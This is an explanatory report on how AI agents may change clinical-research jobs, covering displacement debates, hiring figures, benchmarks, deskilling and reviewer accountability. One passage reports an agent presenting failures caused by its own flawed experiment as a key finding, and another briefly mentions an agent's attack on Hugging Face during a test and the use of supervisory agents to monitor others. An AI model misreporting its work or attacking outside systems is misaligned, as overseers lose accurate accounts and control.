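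EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) reports that inspectors of European trials found some sponsors could not produce adequate evidence that they had validated their data collection systems. Inspectors may then recommend that the agency not use the data when it assesses the drug. If a vendor will not give inspectors access to the necessary documents, sponsors must not use its system, even if many other companies do. The notice does not mention AI, but an agent that handles trial data is also a computerised system. A sponsor should therefore secure access to the vendor's validation documents and the agent's logs by contract before the first run.

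## Whether agents displace data scientists and clinicians

People are needed to review an agent's work and keep a record of it. There may be fewer of them than did the work before, or they may have different jobs, so the claim that agents "replace" data managers can mean several things.

Suppose a sponsor employs ten data managers, and an agent takes over finding discrepancies in its trial databases. The data managers have lost one of their tasks. Their jobs have changed if they now spend the day deciding which of the agent's queries to send. The sponsor is hiring fewer people if it doesn't replace the next two who leave, and the occupation disappears only if sponsors stop employing data managers altogether. An experiment that finds a time saving supports the claim about tasks, but it doesn't establish that sponsors will hire fewer people, since they may use the time to run more trials.

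### The case for displacement

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). The forecast advertises Anthropic's AI products, but it also invites regulation and public hostility, so self-interest doesn't fully explain it.

Agents could displace staff in clinical research without being as good as an experienced statistician, because a company needs fewer people as soon as three people with agents can do the work of five. Much of the work in a trial is digital and follows a written specification, which makes it easier to hand over to agents than most office work. Agents also improve within months, while a data manager may need years to retrain.

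The Remote Labor Index measures this improvement on real freelance projects, including data analysis, architecture and animation. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and count how often it is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was introduced in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for the newer Fable 5.2. These results are strong evidence that agents can take over more and more tasks, but weaker evidence about jobs, because a freelance project ends on delivery, whereas a trial's programmer may have to answer a regulator's questions years later.

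### The case for reassignment to supervision

Others expect people to move from doing the work to supervising it. Andrew Mackinnon, an executive at Medable, told PharmaVoice that agents might just reshuffle responsibilities and help clear a backlog of promising drugs that companies lack time to develop. Ken Getz, who directs a drug development research centre at Tufts University, told Buntz that agents can take over routine data management and free people for more important decisions. Lotz and Wenzel expect researchers to do fewer analyses themselves and spend more time deciding what to analyse and whether the findings hold up.

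This side can point to a great deal of unmet demand and argue that agents would ease a staff shortage rather than replace staff. Janice Chang, who heads the industry group TransCelerate BioPharma, told Buntz that trial sites are "understaffed and overwhelmed". If each trial needs less labour, sponsors can afford more trials, and each one needs investigators, coordinators and people to check the agents.

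Many who make this case have a commercial interest in it. Medable sells agents to companies whose staff have to be willing to use them, and a promise that nobody will lose a job makes the sale easier. ICON's *Why augmentation, not automation, is the better approach to intelligent medical writing* (2026) comes from a contract research organisation, which would lose business if sponsors thought software could write their documents. Getz's position is more independent, although researchers at Tufts modelled the financial value of Medable's agent. Companies that sell AI appear on both sides of the debate, so readers cannot tell which way a forecast is biased just from knowing that the forecaster sells AI.

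Some clinicians with no product to sell expect agents to redistribute their work instead of removing it. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Participants expected less routine administration and better coordination of care, but also more monitoring, checking and handling of exceptions. They thought a clinician who delegates an action is still responsible for it. The participants volunteered, and they mostly described what they expected of agents, so the interviews are better evidence of professional opinion than of changes in workload.

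Supervising agents may also turn out to be a temporary job. When a data manager corrects an agent's queries and records her reasons, the developer can use those corrections to train the next version. Gans and Landry (2026) model this situation in *Training Your Replacement*. They start from a standard model in which a firm pays workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if the firm catches them shirking. A worker whose job will end once the AI has learned it has less to lose, so the firm has to pay her more while she trains it, and she can even end up better off. She can also obstruct the training while still doing her job, for example by leaving exceptions unlabelled. Gans and Landry show that a completion bonus removes the incentive to delay if it is the right size and workers believe the firm will pay it.

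The model implies a risk to the records that sponsors need, though it doesn't predict how many people will lose their jobs in clinical research. A reviewer who suspects that her explanations will be used to train her replacement has a reason to write "corrected" and nothing more. The sponsor would then lack part of the account it needs if someone later finds an error. The sponsor should tell reviewers beforehand whether it will use their corrections for training.

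### What the employment figures show

Drug companies had much better agents in 2026 than in 2025, yet they cut fewer jobs, which is not what one would expect if agents were the main cause of layoffs. *Biopharma layoffs rise YOY in October but sharply trend down for 2026* (Gabriel, 2026) reports that more companies cut staff and more employees were affected in October 2026 than a year earlier. But October was the first month of 2026 with such an increase, and the year's total is very unlikely to come close to that for 2025.

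Demand for outsourced trial work is also growing. In the third quarter of 2026, ICON won $3.15 billion of net new business, or $1.56 for every dollar of revenue, and its backlog of contracted work rose 4.8% to $24.5 billion (ICON, 2026). Sponsors are still paying contract research organisations to run trials, but these figures don't measure how many people ICON needs, since a company can sign more contracts and assign fewer people to each.

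Neither figure captures positions that companies never advertise. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its model Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Companies that buy an AI model are not typical employers, and their accounts don't prove that AI caused the drop in hiring. Still, a company might plausibly leave vacancies unfilled to avoid the cost of dismissals.

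Anthropic has published more detailed figures about its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose, and the junior share of technical hiring fell, from 27% to 9% according to Dominguez. The number of junior hires would have stayed the same if technical hiring had tripled. Anthropic also builds the agents and has strong reasons to use them heavily, so its experience may indicate where other companies are heading but not how soon they will get there.

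For the wider economy, TechInformed reports on a March 2026 paper by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They found no systematic increase in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release, but tentative evidence that hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 into those occupations had slowed. This agrees with the company interviews. In an Anthropic survey, people in the quarter most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

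There seem to be no public figures that would settle the question for clinical research. Such figures would need to count data managers, programmers and writers separately and compare employers that use agents heavily with similar ones that don't. Employers' explanations are a poor substitute, because a company that blames AI for layoffs may be presenting ordinary cost-cutting as progress, and one that denies any connection may want to reassure its remaining staff.

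Some changes would also not show up in a count of jobs. Jon Newton argues in Clinical Leader's *Everyone Is A Consultant Now* that consultants, specialists and boutique firms are replacing the "vanishing middle" of clinical research. A data manager who leaves a large company and returns as a contractor is still in the occupation, but she may have lost her job security, and her former employer may no longer train anyone to succeed her.

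### The Medidata survey

It may be too early to see a large effect. Medidata, which sells software for clinical trials, commissioned the Everest Group to survey 200 senior decision-makers at drug companies, biotechnology firms and contract research organisations. Buntz reports that 82% of those using AI in trial operations had 18 months' experience or less. Many large trials take longer than that, so most of these organisations can't yet have used AI throughout such a trial.

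The survey also found that 63% of respondents mandate human oversight, and Medidata (2026) adds that 64.5% require legal and compliance review. Mandated oversight could mean that a team checks every output or that a manager signs off once a week. The 63% figure also covers AI in general, including tools that don't plan or act, so it doesn't measure how many companies supervise agents.

Medidata's announcement emphasises that 72.9% of early adopters, those with more than 18 months' experience, report shorter trials. This group probably consists of only a few dozen people, reporting on their own projects. Their trials may also have become shorter for other reasons, because an organisation that adopts AI early may be better run in general. (The announcement contains a different 82%, the share of respondents who expect a return of two to three times their investment.)

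### Evidence by occupation

The table applies the earlier distinctions to six occupations. The last column is a judgement based on evidence about tasks, because employment figures for these occupations are lacking.

| Occupation | Work that agents can take over | Work that remains | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical programmer | Converting data to a standard format, and writing one of two independent programs | The other program, and resolving differences | Fewer junior hires |
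| Biostatistician | Standard calculations and first drafts of plans | Choosing the question, method and assumptions | Changed job |
| Data manager | Finding discrepancies and drafting queries | Deciding which are real | Changed job, and possibly fewer hires |
| Medical writer | First drafts | Interpreting results and looking for omissions | Changed job, and possibly fewer hires |
| Trial coordinator | Searching records | Seeing patients and answering queries | Changed job |
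| Physician investigator | Gathering evidence | Medical decisions | Changed job |

Statistical programmers are the most exposed to displacement. Venu Mallarapu of the software company eClinical Solutions described to Buntz how its agents read the raw data and a specification, write the programs that convert the data to a standard format, and run them. The programmer sees how confident the system is in each conversion and uses that to decide where to spend her time. Converting data to a standard format is a common task for programmers, and one they can learn on. Mallarapu says that a human remains in the loop throughout, but a programmer who checks conversions can presumably handle more trials than one who writes the programs for them.

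The hardest part of a biostatistician's job is often deciding what to estimate and which assumptions are acceptable. An agent can propose an analysis plan, and in the Moorfields experiment it chose suitable methods every time, but the analysis was of a familiar kind. A company may therefore need as many people to make these choices as it does now, but fewer to carry them out.

The effect on data managers depends on whether the work grows faster than their productivity. The average phase 3 trial collected 67% more data points in 2025 than in 2020. Suppose the number of trials stays constant and the work grows in proportion to the data:

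staff needed = growth in data ÷ growth in output per person

If agents raise each person's output by 60%, as assumed in one model of several cooperating agents, a sponsor needs about 4% more people than before (1.67 ÷ 1.6 = 1.04), because the additional data use up the whole gain. If output triples, as in the vendor's experiment with Octozi, the sponsor needs a little over half as many (1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56). Neither productivity estimate comes from a real trial, so nobody knows yet which result is closer. Staffing also depends on how much data sponsors choose to collect. The study behind the 67% classified nearly a third of phase 3 procedures and their data as non-core or non-essential, and suggested that AI may discourage sponsors from cutting them. Some data managers may therefore keep their jobs because agents make it cheaper to collect these data.

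Evidence about medical writers is thin. Buntz cites an April 2026 poll in which about 300 life science professionals reported most of AI's value in regulatory and reporting work, which includes much of what medical writers do. But that value could come from producing documents faster, employing fewer writers, or both.

Coordinators do much of their work in person, such as drawing blood, explaining the trial and sitting with patients who are filling in questionnaires. An agent that searches records doesn't do any of this, and in Parikh's trial it didn't save staff time on the search either. Agents at the sponsor can also create work at the site. Pamela Tenaerts, Medable's chief medical officer, warned Buntz that if sponsors become much more efficient at sending queries, the sites have to handle them.

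Physician investigators are the best protected from displacement, because Good Clinical Practice reserves medical decisions for qualified physicians and patients still have to be examined. There is no statistical evidence that agents are displacing them. But if an agent gathers the evidence, one investigator may be able to supervise more participants.

### How well current models do research work

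Tests on narrow tasks can't show whether an agent could do someone's job. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand that task to the model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in the November results, none of six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Otherwise the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, had trouble identifying the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better human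 work. That preference is a reason for caution about having a model review another model's analysis.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs returned nothing, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The agent in the Moorfields experiment made a similar mistake when it explained a reversed effect without rechecking its code. In a clinical trial, an agent might report that a drug has few side effects at one hospital when that hospital's data never arrived.

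A score of 65% doesn't mean that a company could dismiss 65% of its staff. As Hong and colleagues point out, the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and a person still has to find and fix each mistake. But a test can also make displacement look further off than it is if it drops the tasks that models have mastered, because the remaining tasks will always look hard. Epoch, for example, removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Scores are also rising quickly, and the best model in October averaged 65%.

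Epoch's tasks involve no patients, no confidential medical records and no treatment codes that an analyst must not see. Nobody at Epoch has to answer to an inspector or decide whether a drug caused a bleed. The test therefore has little bearing on the work of investigators or coordinators. It is more relevant to statisticians and medical writers, who, like Epoch's staff, plan analyses and decide which findings matter. It may underestimate how well agents would do programmers' work, because the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and a trial's programs follow a much more detailed specification than most of Epoch's research.

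### Who learns to review

Supervisors who keep their jobs may become worse at them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate lowers patients' later risk of bowel cancer and death, as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes.

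In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to point out suspicious growths on the screen. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

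According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the AI, they assigned examinations at random to be done with or without it, so doctors couldn't have kept the easy patients for one group. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop. The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher rates. This may mean that skilled doctors are also vulnerable, but we would expect the same pattern by chance alone, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary period.

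The study also can't show whether the skill comes back with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss in only this study. A single study doesn't prove that all reviewers lose skill, but it is a reason to test them. A sponsor could have its statisticians and data managers do a few tasks each month without the agent and see whether their accuracy falls.

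Juniors may never acquire the skill in the first place. Lotz and Wenzel argue that people who have never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent is doing one correctly. The mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most, is consistent with this. Yet agents take over entry-level work first. Hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise, and it isn't clear where applicants will acquire that judgement if companies hire fewer juniors.

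The shortage would take years to appear. In an invented example, a company has 20 senior programmers, two of whom leave each year, and one junior in three becomes a senior after five years. The company has to hire six juniors a year to keep the number of seniors constant. If it cuts this to two, the number of seniors stays the same for five years, because the juniors it hired earlier are still being promoted. After that it loses about 1.3 seniors a year, and ten years after the cut it has about 13 left. It could hire seniors from other companies, unless they have made the same cut.

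One solution is double programming, in which the agent writes one program and a junior writes the other from the plan, without seeing the agent's version. This gives the sponsor an independent check and gives the junior practice. A senior then goes through every difference with the junior. This saves less money than letting the agent write both programs, but two programs from the same agent are a poor check, as the missing eyes in the Moorfields experiment showed.

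### Does accountability protect jobs?

A rule that requires someone to sign for an agent's work doesn't require a sponsor to keep a whole team, although supporters of reassignment often assume that the need for accountability will preserve people's jobs. The sponsor is accountable for an analysis whether twelve people worked on it or two, and even the "AI guarantor" proposed in the *Hastings Center Report* would be one person.

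The European Medicines Agency already allows one pathologist using AIM-NASH to replace the usual panel of two or three. That pathologist still signs the scores and remains accountable for them, but most slides need only one reader.

How much work accountability protects depends on how long it takes to check an output and how many outputs people check. Suppose staff need two minutes to make an eligibility judgement by hand and 20 seconds to check one by an agent. For 10,000 judgements:

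- making them all by hand takes 333 hours;
- checking all of the agent's judgements takes 56 hours;
- checking a random 10% takes less than 6 hours.

One investigator can be accountable in all three cases. Even the strictest review leaves people with a sixth of the work, and the sponsor can reduce that further by changing the sampling plan. Where a proper check takes as long as the original task, as it did for the staff in Parikh's trial, the sponsor needs just as many people. Those jobs are safe only until someone finds a faster way to check the work.

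Companies have a strong incentive to find alternatives to human review. At Anthropic, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. Dominguez reports that an agent spends about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. A manager who pays for both sees the person as the bottleneck. Hiring more reviewers is one way to remove it, and the Duke Clinical Research Institute brief (DCRI, 2026) lists another, which is to use supervisory agents.

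METR had to do something similar when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's test. Buntz reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and that examining them by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible". METR gave much of the analysis to other agents, which wrote well over 1,000 pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings. Its staff found some of the errors later. They were still accountable for the report, even though there were too few of them to read all the evidence. Trials are more tightly controlled, and a sponsor can plan its reviews in advance, but it must also decide whether to give the analysis to other agents when an agent produces more than its staff can read.

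Requiring sponsors to measure how many errors reviewers catch would protect reviewers' jobs better than requiring reviewers to sign off on agents' work. If a sponsor had to show that its staff catch, say, 90% of planted errors in the hours they are given, it could not assign one person the work of ten without failing the test. The requirement would protect jobs only while reviewers catch errors that software misses, which is also the only time their review helps patients.
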